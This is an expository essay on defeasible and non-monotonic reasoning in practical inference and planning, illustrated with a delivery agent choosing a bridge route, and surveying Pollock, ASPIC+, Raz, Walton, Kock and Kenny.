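# Exceptions to recommended actions: monotonic and non-monotonic reasoning in planning

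## What it means for a recommendation to survive new information

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. A doctor does it when choosing a treatment, and so does a planner, a computer program that works out a series of actions for a robot or a delivery fleet. New information can easily overturn the conclusions, as when a phone call makes a plan that was sensible at nine o'clock unworkable by ten. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than forty years over how a reasoning system should handle such changes. One approach builds exceptions into the rules of inference, so that a conclusion stands unless something turns up against it. The other keeps ordinary deduction and states its assumptions as premises, so that a bad conclusion always traces back to a false premise.

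The problem goes back to Aristotle, who gave deduction the central place in scientific understanding but thought that reasoning about everyday matters relies on generalisations that hold only for the most part, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. Logicians after him worked almost entirely on deduction. Philosophers of knowledge and of law returned to everyday reasoning in the middle of the twentieth century, followed by researchers in artificial intelligence. In the 1960s, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that a program reasoning about actions has to assume many things it hasn't been told. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted an issue to this work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes as the field's coming of age. That same year, Israel's *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?*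 (1980) argued that the motivation for all of this work was a confusion.

### A van, a bridge and a deadline

Take a delivery agent, a program that directs a van. At ten in the morning the van is at a depot with a consignment of vaccine, and the clinic that needs the vaccine by noon is on the far side of a river. The bridge is twenty minutes away and the clinic is twenty minutes beyond it. There is another crossing upstream, but that route takes an hour and a half from the depot. The agent recommends the bridge, and its reasoning comes to this:

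- Goal: The vaccine must be at the clinic by noon.
- Means-end premise: If the van sets out by the bridge route now, the vaccine will be at the clinic by noon.
- Conclusion: The van should set out by the bridge route now.

This is a practical inference, which goes from a goal and a belief about how to reach it to a conclusion about what to do. *Decision Support for Practical Reasoning*, by Girle, Hitchcock and colleagues, treats such reasoning as something software can help a decision maker with, as the agent does here. The two-premise form is standard. In Audi's *Practical reasoning and ethical decision* (2006), one premise expresses an end, the other expresses a means to it, and the conclusion is a practical judgment.

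The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a disagreement among philosophers over whether such reasoning ends in a belief about what one ought to do, an intention, or the action itself. The disagreement matters little for an agent that only advises, because its output is a statement about what the van should do, and such a statement can follow or fail to follow from others in the ordinary way.

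This conclusion does not yet follow, because the agent's premise claims only that taking the bridge will achieve the goal, not that it is necessary. Broome (2002), in *Practical reasoning*, counts a piece of practical reasoning as correct when the content of the intention and the content of the belief about means form a valid inference. If the bridge were the only way over the river, the reasoning would pass this test, because "the vaccine will be there by noon" and "it will be there by noon only if the van takes the bridge" together entail "the van will take the bridge". But there are two crossings, so nothing about taking the bridge follows by deduction from the goal and the premise that the bridge would achieve it. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments*, call this form of reasoning abductive, because it runs backwards from an effect to something that would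 cause it.

The argument needs a further premise, the linking premise: if the vaccine must be at the clinic by noon, and the bridge route will get it there by then, the van should take the bridge route. This premise may be open to doubt, but adding it makes the argument valid. In a valid argument the premises entail the conclusion, so there is no possible situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. If a flood closed the bridge at dawn and nobody told the agent, the argument is still valid but it is unsound, because the bridge route will not get the vaccine there by noon. The van meets a barrier at 10:20, is back at the depot at 10:40, and reaches the clinic by the upstream crossing at 12:10.

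### One step, two kinds of consequence

Now suppose that somebody does tell the agent. What becomes of the inference?

In ordinary deductive logic, nothing does. Deductive consequence is monotonic, a property usually written like this, where Σ is a set of premises, φ a conclusion, ψ any further statement whatever, and ⊨ stands for "entails":

If Σ ⊨ φ, then Σ ∪ {ψ} ⊨ φ.

A set of premises Σ entails a conclusion φ when φ is true in every situation in which all of Σ is true. Adding a premise never removes a conclusion, because a new premise can rule out some of these situations but cannot add any, so it cannot introduce a counterexample.

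In a simplified version of the morning, suppose the van sets out by the bridge route and only three things can happen.

| Morning | Bridge | Road beyond the bridge | Vaccine there by noon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | clear | yes |
| B | open | blocked | no |
| C | closed | clear | no |

The fact that the van has set out does not entail an arrival time, since mornings B and C are both possible. If we add the means-end premise that the vaccine will be there by noon if the van sets out by the bridge route, only morning A remains, and arrival by noon follows. If we then add that the bridge is closed, no morning remains. Arrival by noon still follows, but only vacuously, because there is no remaining morning in which it fails. Its negation follows too, since an inconsistent set of premises entails every statement in classical logic. This is a fairly clear sign that one of the premises should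 be dropped.

The non-monotonic version of the step starts from a weaker premise, that a van setting out by the bridge route *normally* gets there by noon. It also uses a weaker test. On one common account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning, a conclusion follows if it is true in the most normal of the situations that fit the premises. Suppose A is the most normal morning. Once the van has set out, all three mornings are possible, but the agent considers only A and concludes that the vaccine will arrive. The agent then learns of the closure. Only C fits this information, so C is now the most normal morning available. The vaccine is late in C, so the agent withdraws its conclusion. It keeps all its premises, which are still true because vans on that route do normally arrive on time. The encyclopedia article *Non-monotonic inference* (2005) gives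 as the defining feature of all such reasoning that new information can lead to the withdrawal of a conclusion even though every original premise is kept.

The textbook example has the same structure. People who know that birds usually fly infer that Tweety flies when they are told that Tweety is a bird. They withdraw that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin, but they still believe that birds usually fly.

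An inference is defeasible if it is reasonable given the available information but further information can overturn it. Non-monotonicity is a property of the consequence relations meant to model such reasoning, not of the reasoning itself. *Nonmonotonic Logic* (Straßer 2025) introduces non-monotonic logics as formal models of defeasible reasoning, and its examples include medical diagnosis and the interpretation of experiments.

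Without monotonicity, new information can overturn a recommendation, but most work in the field keeps a weaker guarantee called cautious monotony. If the premises support both ψ and φ, then adding φ to the premises leaves ψ supported, so news the agent already expected cannot overturn the recommendation. In the toy morning, the agent concludes that the vaccine will arrive and that the bridge is open. If a traffic report then confirms that the bridge is open, mornings A and B remain, A is still the more normal, and the recommendation stands. A stronger principle, rational monotony, protects a conclusion against every addition whose denial the premises did not support, and so also covers news about which the agent had no opinion either way. This principle is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-monotonic logic cites a counterexample by Robert Stalnaker. A non-monotonic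 recommendation therefore survives a good deal of new information, but it has no general protection from news that contradicts what the agent expected.

### Withdrawing a premise and losing an inference

An agent that reasons deductively can stop recommending the bridge after it hears about the flood. The most common confusion in the subject is to think that monotonicity prevents this, which comes from treating logic as instructions for changing one's beliefs.

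Harman (1984) argues in *Logic and Reasoning* that reasoning is a procedure for revising one's view, which can mean giving up beliefs as well as adding them. An argument or proof does neither. Modus ponens, the pattern that leads from *p* and *if p then q* to *q*, is a fact about what implies what. Someone who believes *p* and *if p then q* need not therefore come to believe *q*. If *q* is absurd, it may be more sensible to give up *p* or the conditional. Even if *q* is harmless, there may be no point in adding it, since a finite mind that stored every consequence of its beliefs would have no room for anything else. Harman discusses only beliefs, not plans or intentions, but his point also applies to the van, because the means-end premise is itself a belief.

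When the deductive agent hears about the flood, it stops believing its means-end premise. The recommendation to take the bridge then has no support, so the agent drops it. If the time is before half past ten, the agent can send the van upstream instead. The old conclusion still follows from the old premises. Monotonicity guarantees only that, not that the premises are true or that taking the bridge is wise.

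The two agents may be impossible to tell apart by their recommendations. Both recommend the bridge at ten, and both recommend the upstream crossing once they hear of the closure. But they could explain the change differently. The deductive agent withdrew a premise that it now thinks is false. The non-monotonic agent still holds every premise it reasoned from at ten, but those premises no longer support taking the bridge once the closure is added to them.

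If the news rules out arriving on time, the agent cannot consistently keep the goal, the means-end premise, the linking premise, the old recommendation and the news, but deduction does not determine which of them to drop. The agent might reasonably distrust the report of the flood. It might also ring the clinic and find out that one o'clock would do, in which case it can drop the goal, and the means-end premise is false but harmless. Theorists of belief revision have tried to describe how to make this choice, for instance by ranking beliefs according to how firmly the agent holds them and giving up the weakest. We can say that β "follows" from α, relative to a fixed set of beliefs, whenever an agent that added α to those beliefs would end up believing β. David Makinson and Peter Gärdenfors noticed that this relation is non-monotonic. An agent can therefore keep its logic deductive and still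 be non-monotonic as a whole, because its revision policy is non-monotonic.

Israel thought that the designers of non-monotonic logics had confused questions about proof with questions about knowledge. In his view, inference is something agents do and is of course non-monotonic, while logic is monotonic by nature and needs no repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning replies that a non-monotonic consequence relation has uses beyond guiding what an agent actually believes, such as planning. A planner can ask what would happen if the van took the bridge, and then what would happen if it went upstream, without believing that it will do either. This reply fairly answers the charge of confusion and shows that non-monotonic consequence is a respectable subject of study and useful to planners, but it doesn't show that they need it.

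An agent may also have to withdraw a recommendation without receiving new information. Suppose its files have contained the weight of the loaded van and a lower weight limit for the bridge since the previous week, but it compares them only at 10:05. John Pollock, who developed one of the main philosophical theories of defeasible reasoning, called this diachronic defeasibility, as opposed to synchronic defeasibility, in which new premises defeat a conclusion. The definition of monotonicity covers only additions to the premises, so it does not apply when an agent changes its conclusion by reasoning further from the same premises.

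### What a planner adds

A planner breaks the means-end premise into smaller parts. It starts from a state, which is a description of how things are at some moment. For example, the van and the vaccine are at the depot, and the bridge is open. The planner also has a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out or before it will have its stated effect, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state.

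| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load | van and vaccine both at the depot | vaccine in the van |
| Drive by the bridge route | van at the depot, bridge open | van at the clinic, forty minutes later |
| Unload | van at the clinic, vaccine in the van | vaccine at the clinic |

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one in which the goal holds. Checking a plan means going through its actions in order. Loading is possible in the first state and puts the vaccine in the van. Driving is possible next, because the van is still at the depot and the bridge is open, and it brings the van to the clinic at about 10:40. Unloading then puts the vaccine at the clinic well before noon. To find the plan, the planner can work backwards from the goal. The vaccine has to be at the clinic, which unloading would achieve. Unloading requires the van to be at the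 clinic with the vaccine inside, so those conditions become goals too. Bench-Capon and Prakken formalise how such subgoals are formed as repeated use of one inference rule, their counterpart of the practical syllogism, the old name for a practical inference laid out in premises.

The check shows that if the starting state is as described and the actions have the effects in the table, then this sequence gets the vaccine to the clinic by noon. This is the agent's means-end premise again, now with the reasoning shown, and that reasoning relies on some unstated assumptions. The vaccine has to stay in the van during the drive, which no line of the table guarantees. The only obstacle the table accounts for is a closed bridge, although ice, a strike or a flat battery would also stop the van, and nobody can list all such conditions in advance (the qualification problem).

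### Where the exceptions go

The agent's reasoning has to account for the flood, the ice and the flat battery somehow, even if only by assuming that nothing of the sort will happen. A rule such as "the bridge route normally works" allows for exceptions, so the agent can drop the conclusion without calling the rule false. Another option is to add premises stating that the bridge is open, the road is clear and nothing else will stop the van. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning, which is discussing laws of nature that have exceptions, explicit conditions of this sort force people to pretend they have an exhaustive list. Ferguson (2003), in *Monotonicity in Practical Reasoning*, instead defends deduction. He regards abandoning it as a radical response to a clash that is only apparent, and proposes a new rule of inference to reconcile monotonic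 logic with defeasibility. Oaksford and Hahn (2006), in *Non-monotonicity and informal reasoning*, reply that conclusions drawn by his rule are vacuous and that his proposal would make every everyday inference sound by definition. If they are right, the soundness of an argument would not help the agent decide whether to send the van.

The first question is whether an agent should represent exceptions to its recommendations in rules that allow for them or in premises that rule them out. The second is which choice fails less badly. This is a separate question because neither choice protects against ignorance. An agent that never hears about the flood sends the van to a closed bridge either way. The two choices may differ in how soon anybody notices the mistake, and in whether they can then use the agent's own reasoning to find its source.

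## The different ways a recommendation can be defeated

The agent should withdraw its recommendation if the bridge is closed or if the clinic has cancelled the delivery, but it should look for another route only in the first case. It therefore needs to know which part of its reasoning the news has undermined.

Most of the vocabulary for defeat comes from John Pollock. In *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, Prakken and Horty trace the idea to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who pointed out in the 1940s that special conditions can defeat an otherwise binding contract. Roderick Chisholm applied the idea to the theory of knowledge, and in 1970 Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeat.

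### Rebutting and undercutting

In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) distinguishes conclusive reasons, which entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which only create a presumption in favour of them. New information can defeat only prima facie reasons. If P is a prima facie reason for Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason to deny Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between P and Q, namely that P would be true only if Q were true.

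His example is an object that looks red, which is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. If somebody who has seen the object in daylight says it is white, that is a rebutting defeater. If the observer instead learns that red lamps are shining on the object, and that red light can make things look red when they are not, that is an undercutting defeater. The observer should stop inferring that the object is red, but has no evidence that it is any other colour, because red things look red under red lamps too.

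Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses a longer example to show what each kind of defeater affects. Someone who has seen many white swans infers that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the inference. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts the inference from Herbert's statement, but it isn't evidence about the color of swans, since Herbert could be right by accident. Herbert's statement no longer defeats the original inference, so that inference is justified again. This is called reinstatement.

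A rebutting defeater counts against every defeasible inference to the conclusion it denies. Herbert's testimony would count just as much against somebody who had read in a book that all swans are white. An undercutting defeater counts against only one inference. Simon's low opinion of Herbert would not count against a second ornithologist's report of a black swan.

### Undermining

A premise can also turn out to be false. ASPIC+, a framework for building argumentation systems, treats this as a separate kind of attack called undermining. Modgil and Prakken's *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* gives an example. We believe that John was in Holland Park one morning, and Holland Park is in London, so we infer that John was in London. The inference is deductive and can't be faulted, but Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which undermines our premise that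 John was in Holland Park.

Suppose next that we believed John was in the park because we saw him there while jogging. We now defeasibly infer "John was in Holland Park" from what we saw, and Jan's report rebuts that conclusion. Finally, we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning and that Jan is his friend. Jan therefore has a reason to lie, which undercuts the inference from his testimony.

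Arguments in ASPIC+ start from premises, some of them axioms that are beyond attack and the rest "ordinary" premises. They proceed by strict rules, which are deductive, and by defeasible rules. A defeasible rule *r* can have a name, *n(r)*, which is a statement that the rule applies. The attacks then have exact definitions:

- Argument A undermines argument B if A concludes ¬φ and φ is an ordinary premise of B.
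- A rebuts B if A concludes ¬φ and B reaches φ by a defeasible rule.
- A undercuts B if A concludes ¬*n(r)* and B uses the defeasible rule *r*.

Undermining and rebutting attacks fail if the attacking argument is weaker, in the designer's ranking, than the part of the argument it attacks, but undercutting attacks succeed regardless of the ranking. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) applies the same definitions to arguments about moral choices.

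Undermining is the only way to attack an argument that uses only strict rules. This applies to the deductive version of the delivery agent.

### Six messages about the bridge

Suppose the agent gets its road reports from a map feed. The feed shows the bridge open, so the agent infers that the bridge is open, then that the van would reach the clinic at about 10:40, and then, given the goal, that the van should take the bridge. Each of these inferences is defeasible. At ten o'clock, one of the following messages comes in.

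| Message | What it attacks | What the agent should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | The belief that the bridge is open | The bridge route will not work, so the van needs another |
| The map feed is stale | The step from "the feed shows the bridge open" to "the bridge is open" | The bridge may or may not be open |
| The clinic has cancelled | The goal | The van has no reason to go by any route |
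| The bridge authority forbids the load | The conclusion that the van should take the bridge | The van should not take the bridge, although it would arrive on time |
| A ferry is faster | Nothing in the argument, but it supports a rival action | The ferry may be better, and the bridge is still a good route |
| The dispatcher tells the agent not to rely on its own judgement | The agent's acting on its argument, however good the argument is | The dispatcher should have the facts and make the choice |

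As with John in the park, how to classify the closure depends on how the agent came to believe that the bridge is open. If that belief were a premise, the closure would undermine it, but the agent inferred it from the feed, so the closure rebuts that inference. In either case the goal is unchanged, and the agent has until half past ten to send the van upstream.

The stale feed undercuts the recommendation to take the bridge, but an out-of-date report that the bridge is open is not evidence that it is closed. An agent that treated it as such evidence might give up its best route needlessly. If a driver calls to say she has just crossed, the agent can still recommend the bridge, because her report doesn't depend on the feed. If the feed was also the agent's only source on the upstream road, the agent has lost its reason to recommend that route too.

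Without the driver's call, the agent does not know whether the bridge is open but still has to act. Pollock thinks an agent should first settle what to believe, recording its ignorance where the evidence doesn't decide the matter, and only then settle what to do. He accepts choosing at random between two equally good picnic sites. But it would be a mistake to choose at random which of two diseases to treat when the evidence favours them equally, if neither is serious when left alone and the wrong treatment would do great harm. The van's situation is more like the patient's, because a wrong guess about the bridge would make it miss its noon deadline, as it did on the morning of the flood. A phone call is therefore worth a few minutes' delay.

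The clinic's cancellation undermines the goal, because nobody wants the vaccine there anymore. The means-end premise is still true, since taking the bridge would get the vaccine there by noon.

For cases like the ferry, Bench-Capon and Prakken add a third form of attack to Pollock's two. An argument for one way of achieving a goal defeats an argument for another way unless the first argument is weaker. An argument's strength depends on the values that its action promotes and demotes. The bridge and the ferry both achieve the goal of arriving by noon, so the ferry's speed counts in its favour only if something else depends on it, such as the driver's next job.

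### Reasons that are excluded or silenced

The dispatcher's message is what Joseph Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It doesn't suggest that the bridge is closed or that the agent has made a mistake. Asarnow, in *The Reasoning View and Defeasible Practical Reasoning*, reports Raz's view that promises and other commitments between people sometimes create such "second-order reasons", and finds it plausible that they work as undercutters. Prakken and Horty also think exclusionary reasons and undercutters are closely related, and note that Raz cited Pollock when he introduced exclusionary reasons in 1975.

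The dispatcher's instruction is only partly like the red lamps. Red lamps make an object's appearance an unreliable guide to its colour. The instruction leaves the reason for using the bridge intact, because the bridge would still get the vaccine there by noon, and the dispatcher may choose it for that reason. The instruction also covers everything the agent works out for itself, so the agent cannot comply by recommending the upstream crossing instead. If the dispatcher had given the instruction because the agent's travel times had been wrong all week, the message would also contain an ordinary undercutter.

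Wanting to do something is usually a reason to do it. On John McDowell's view, as Asarnow presents it, a moral prohibition "silences" that reason, so the person has no reason to do the forbidden thing. The more familiar view is that the person still has the reason but the prohibition outweighs it.

### Defeat and outweighing

Asarnow defines defeat specifically for practical reasoning, which he takes to be defeasible in the same way as everyday reasoning about facts. Good practical reasoning leads from some beliefs and desires to an intention. A fact is a defeater for a piece of such reasoning if the reasoning would no longer be good once the reasoner added a belief in that fact to the premises. Nobody needs to know the fact, so a flood at dawn is a defeater even if nobody tells the agent. For Pollock, by contrast, what an agent is justified in believing depends on the information it has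 and how far it has reasoned, so the uninformed agent is justified in believing that the van will arrive.

Asarnow's main case is a variation on one by Bernard Williams. A customer orders Scotch, but the bartender serves gasoline, which the customer takes to be Scotch. Williams thought it natural to say that such a person has no reason to drink it. The obvious explanation is that the customer's reasoning depends on a false belief about what is in the glass, which would make this a case of undermining.

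Asarnow shows that this explanation fails. Suppose the customer also wants to look sophisticated and correctly believes that sipping the drink will briefly achieve this. This second piece of reasoning has only true premises, and it goes from an end to a means in the ordinary way. If true premises and good reasoning were enough to provide a reason, the customer would have a reason to drink gasoline. Asarnow proposes that only undefeated reasoning provides reasons. The fact that the glass contains gasoline is a defeater, because drinking it would frustrate the customer's deep commitment to self-preservation.

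Mark Schroeder does not share this intuition. He accepts that there are reasons of this sort, such as a reason to grind up and eat one's car if one's diet is short of iron, but holds that other reasons outweigh them. Asarnow replies that Schroeder must then explain why such reasons always weigh so little, which has proved very difficult.

Asarnow argues, however, that an outweighed reason is still a reason. If a reason were defeated whenever there was a stronger reason to do something else, a person with two good options would have no reason to take the slightly worse one. He proposes that reasoning can be better or worse. An outweighed reason belongs to reasoning that is sound and undefeated but weaker than other sound and undefeated reasoning for an incompatible action. Jonathan Way, who also explains reasons in terms of good reasoning, disagrees and treats outweighed reasons as defeated.

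If the delivery agent prefers the ferry and the ferry then breaks down, it can go back to the bridge without learning anything new about the bridge. But if a stale feed has undercut the recommendation to take the bridge, the agent needs fresh evidence before it can make that recommendation again.

Asarnow doesn't provide a general way to tell which considerations defeat and which only outweigh. He suggests that strict moral prohibitions and conflicts with an agent's deepest commitments can defeat reasoning about means, but he calls this a design specification for a theory. He leaves open how strict the prohibition or how deep the commitment has to be.

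False reports are a further difficulty. Suppose a stranger on another continent falsely says that the bartender has poisoned a glass of Scotch. The fact that the stranger said so looks like a defeater for drinking the Scotch. Asarnow doubts that it is one, but in case it is, he offers a stricter definition, on which a fact is a genuine defeater only if no further fact would make the reasoning good again. Adding the fact that the Scotch is not poisoned restores the reasoning, so the stranger's statement is merely misleading. This may be a good account of which reasons people have, but it is little help to an agent that receives a hoax message about a flood, because the agent would already have to know that the bridge was open to apply the test.

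### Kock's objection

Kock (2007), in *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, thinks that outweighing is the normal case when people argue about what to do, and that talk of presumptions and rebuttals misdescribes it. He is criticising Douglas Walton, who holds that an argument for an action creates a presumption in its favour, so anyone who disagrees has to rebut the argument or accept the action for the time being. Kock compares this to a toggle switch, which can only be on or off.

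Most proposals have real arguments for and against them. In debates about adopting the euro, one argument in favour was that travellers would have to change money less often. This was true, relevant and impossible to rebut, but hardly anybody thought it settled the question. It could also reasonably matter more to a business traveller than to somebody who rarely went abroad. Kock blames the switch model for a bad habit in public debate, where politicians deny every opposing point because admitting one would seem to concede the whole proposal.

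Kock is right about the ferry, and he would be right about a toll on the bridge, which is a reason against the bridge route that leaves the reasons for it intact. His objection has much less force against the closure or the stale feed. When the bridge is closed, the route is no longer fast, so there is no speed advantage to weigh against the closure. Kock himself says that the premises of a practical argument may be true or false, though he thinks the proposal they support can be neither.

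Some defeasible systems do not treat defeat as all or nothing. Bench-Capon and Prakken first combine the arguments for and against each action, so that its good and bad side effects count together. They then compare actions by the values each promotes and demotes, and agents can rank these values differently. If several ways of achieving the goal are still acceptable, they leave the final choice outside the logic. This gives Kock much of what he wants, although a ranking of values is cruder than the degrees of strength he has in mind.

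### Critical questions as a checklist

Walton attaches a set of critical questions to each common form of argument. The version for practical reasoning that Kock quotes from a 1996 book has four questions. Are there other ways of achieving the goal? Is the action possible? Does the agent have other goals to take into account? Does the action have other consequences to take into account?

Atkinson extended the list to sixteen by dividing the goal into the state of affairs that the action brings about, the features of that state that the agent wants, and the value that makes those features desirable. In the van's case, the state might be that the vaccine is in the clinic's refrigerator, the desired feature that patients can have their injections, and the value public health. An argument can then go wrong at more points. For example, the vaccine might arrive on a day when there is no nurse to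 give it.

Bench-Capon and Prakken sort most of the sixteen questions by function. Two concern preconditions: whether the circumstances are as the agent believes (is the bridge open?) and whether the action is possible (is there a driver?). Another is whether the action will have its stated consequences even in those circumstances, and a negative answer is an undercutter. Seven questions introduce a separate argument to compare with the original. Three of these concern alternatives, three concern side effects, and one concerns whether the action would rule out something else worth doing, such as a second delivery. Five more matter only where agents differ, for instance over what counts as a legitimate value. One of the side-effect questions is whether the action promotes some other value, and a positive answer strengthens the recommendation rather than defeating it.

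An agent that worked through this list at ten o'clock would check the bridge, look for a ferry and consider whether the delivery still served any purpose. The list is useful for this, but it guarantees only that the agent has considered each heading. The agent must still use further defeasible reasoning to find the answers, and that reasoning may also rely on a stale feed. Some of the headings are also very broad. The question of whether the action will have its stated consequences includes the whole qualification problem.

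The list of headings is also incomplete. None of the sixteen covers the dispatcher's instruction, which concerns who should decide, not the merits of the bridge. The list's history gives no reason to think sixteen is the final number. According to Kock, the first version, from 1990, did not even include the question about other goals.

Robert Pinto, whom Kock cites, argues that many critical questions are only prompts, so somebody who raises the possibility of a better explanation has not weakened an argument until they have named one. The same seems right for the van, because if asking "might there be a ferry?" were enough to suspend a recommendation, the agent could never act on one. But the agent should have an answer to whether the bridge can carry the van before recommending anything. Walton later accepted, in work with Prakken and Chris Reed, that the burden of proof may vary from one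 question to another.

### A ban that fits two categories

The ban on the load is hard to classify. It can be read as a rebutting defeater of the recommendation, because it is a reason not to take the bridge. The bridge's speed is then still a reason to take it, and the agent has to compare the two reasons. But if the ban works the way McDowell thinks moral prohibitions do, it is closer to an undercutting defeater, and the bridge's speed is no reason to take it at all.

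At ten o'clock the two readings lead to the same recommendation, because the upstream crossing will get the vaccine there by half past eleven. By 10:35 the recommendations can differ, because only the bridge is fast enough to meet the deadline. Suppose a patient's life depends on meeting it. If the ban rebuts, an agent whose designer ranked lives above traffic rules will recommend the bridge. If the ban undercuts, the attack succeeds in ASPIC+ whatever the ranking, so the agent will send the van upstream and the vaccine will arrive too late.

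Neither reading suits every ban. A ban meant to reduce wear on the road surface is a reason to weigh against the delivery, and saving a life outweighs it. If the authority imposed the ban because the deck would collapse under the load, the message defeats the recommendation in the same way as the closure, since the van would not reach the other side. A written exemption for emergency deliveries would undercut the ban and reinstate the recommendation. ASPIC+ can represent all of these cases, but the designer has to find out which one the bridge authority meant. A deductive agent needs the same information. Its premises about the road and the goal are still true, so the ban has to falsify the premise linking them to the recommendation. Somebody has to write a better linking premise that states how urgent a delivery must be to override the ban.

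Storing all six messages as "do not take the bridge" would be simpler. Prakken and Horty describe a similar simplification in research on semantic networks. Something like Pollock's distinction appeared independently in the "uncancel" links of Scott Fahlman's networks in 1979. It then disappeared from the formal theories of those networks because the theories were simpler without it, and it came back because Pollock insisted on it.

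A "do not" entry is in effect a rebutting defeater with its grounds deleted. It keeps the van off the bridge in all six cases, so the missing grounds could go unnoticed for some time. But when the clinic cancels, an agent with only this entry will still send the vaccine there by the upstream crossing. When the feed goes stale, the entry will count as evidence against the report of a driver who has just crossed the bridge. When the ferry breaks down, the entry will rule out the only other quick route. The agent also can't tell when to delete the entry. It should do so when the bridge reopens if the message was about a closure, at the next update if it was about the feed, and when the dispatcher says so if it was an instruction.

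## Whether practical inference is itself non-monotonic

News of a faster ferry may change what the agent should recommend, even though it contradicts nothing in the agent's argument for the bridge. Whether it does depends partly on what the agent believed about the bridge. The agent may have believed that the bridge was the only way to get the vaccine there by noon (a necessary means), one way among others (a sufficient means), or the best way (a best means). Each belief supports a different kind of argument.

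### Necessary, sufficient and best means

Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of the modern logic of norms, gave a much-discussed example of a necessary means, which *Instrumental Reasoning Reconsidered* (Spielthenner, 2008) examines closely. Von Wright wants to make a hut habitable. It will not become habitable unless he heats it, so he must heat it. *Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* (Lewiński, 2014) sets out reasoning of this kind as modus ponens, in which no extra premise can remove the conclusion. The hut will be habitable, and it will be habitable only if someone heats it, so someone will heat it.

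But von Wright's own first premise is about what the agent wants, and his conclusion is about what the agent must do. Spielthenner thinks this version is a fallacy. If an action is necessary for what the agent wants, he won't get it without acting, but he may not get it even if he acts. The stove, for example, may be too small to make any difference.

Spielthenner tests the pattern on two mountaineers who want to reach a peak that they can climb only by the eastern route. If nothing else matters to them and the route does lead to the top, they must take it. But suppose a southern route leads to a glacial lake, which they would rather see than the view from the peak. Then they must not take the eastern route, even though they still want to reach the peak and that route is still the only way up. If they like the lake and the peak equally, they may take either route.

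*Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) explains that even an inference to a necessary means is defeasible, because a rational plan may leave some of a person's desires unsatisfied. In Lewiński's example, if the only way he could get to a conference in Amsterdam were to kill the colleagues competing for the travel money, he should forget the conference. Whether the inference is defeasible therefore depends on whether the person has decided on the goal or merely desires it. Somebody who merely wants a habitable hut can keep that desire and leave the hut cold, but somebody who has decided that the hut will be habitable can avoid heating it only by reversing that decision, which withdraws a premise.

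The usual example of reasoning about sufficient means is Anthony Kenny's train. A traveller has to be in London at 4.15. The 2.30 train would get him there on time, so he decides to take it. Lewiński points out that this inference has the form of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Further premises can also easily overturn its conclusion. Spielthenner adds a bus that arrives at the same time, and the traveller may then take either. If the bus is cheaper and he prefers the lower fare, he must not take the train.

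Some philosophers conclude that only reasoning to necessary means is valid. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, disagrees. A hungry person who eats a sandwich could have eaten something else, but the reasoning was still sound. Even a necessary means is worth taking only if it belongs to some sufficient set of means, since there is no point in starting the car if the garage door won't open. Small seems right. The planner's bridge route is merely sufficient, and a theory of practical reasoning that allowed only necessary means would exclude it along with most other plans.

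Another way to repair the argument is to add a premise that the chosen means is the best. Lewiński imagines two colleagues in Lisbon who could reach Amsterdam by kayak, on a direct flight for €300 or on an equally good one for €200. The cheaper flight is the obvious choice, and a premise that it is the best way explains why. John Searle, whom Lewiński quotes, calls such a premise "fishy-sounding", because logic does not settle what "best, all things considered" means. Small worries that sometimes the only evidence that a person thought one means better is that he took it. He may have picked the more pleasant way without ever aiming to do the thing as pleasantly as possible.

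Spielthenner illustrates reasoning about the best means with a flight to Paris. A traveller concludes that he should fly Air France because it is cheaper than Lufthansa and there is no other difference. Then he learns that KLM is cheaper still. Spielthenner regards the first conclusion as defeated and therefore describes practical reasoning as non-monotonic. But the example does not establish this, because the KLM flight can be read as contradicting a premise. If one of the premises was that Air France had the cheapest flight, the KLM fare shows that premise to be false. If the premises gave only the two fares, they did not establish which flight was cheapest, and the traveller was assuming that there were no others. His argument then needs a completeness premise, a statement that no options exist beyond those considered, and the KLM flight contradicts that premise.

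People who will settle for something good enough are less exposed to such surprises. If a homeowner will accept any offer of at least €100,000, an offer of that amount still meets the standard after a neighbour says that somebody else might pay €120,000.

### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

Kenny thought that reasoning to a sufficient means needed its own rules, which he proposed in "Practical Inference" (1966) and restated in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975). Small compares them with the rules of ordinary logic, which ensure that nobody passes from a true assertion to a false one. Kenny's rules preserve satisfactoriness instead of truth, ensuring that nobody passes from a plan that will satisfy their desires to one that will not.

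Goals and decisions in this system are fiats, which specify how things are to be. A fiat is satisfied if things turn out that way. The rules are the mirror image of ordinary logic. "I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone", so a person whose goal is to hug someone may infer the plan of hugging Fred. Facts may help. If a plan together with the facts entails the goal, the reasoner may go from the goal and the facts to the plan. For a plan P, a set of facts F and goals G₁ to Gₙ, the test is this:

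P is satisfactory if F ∪ {P} ⊨ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ.

The bridge plan passes because the agent's means-end premise and the statement that the van sets out by the bridge route together entail the goal.

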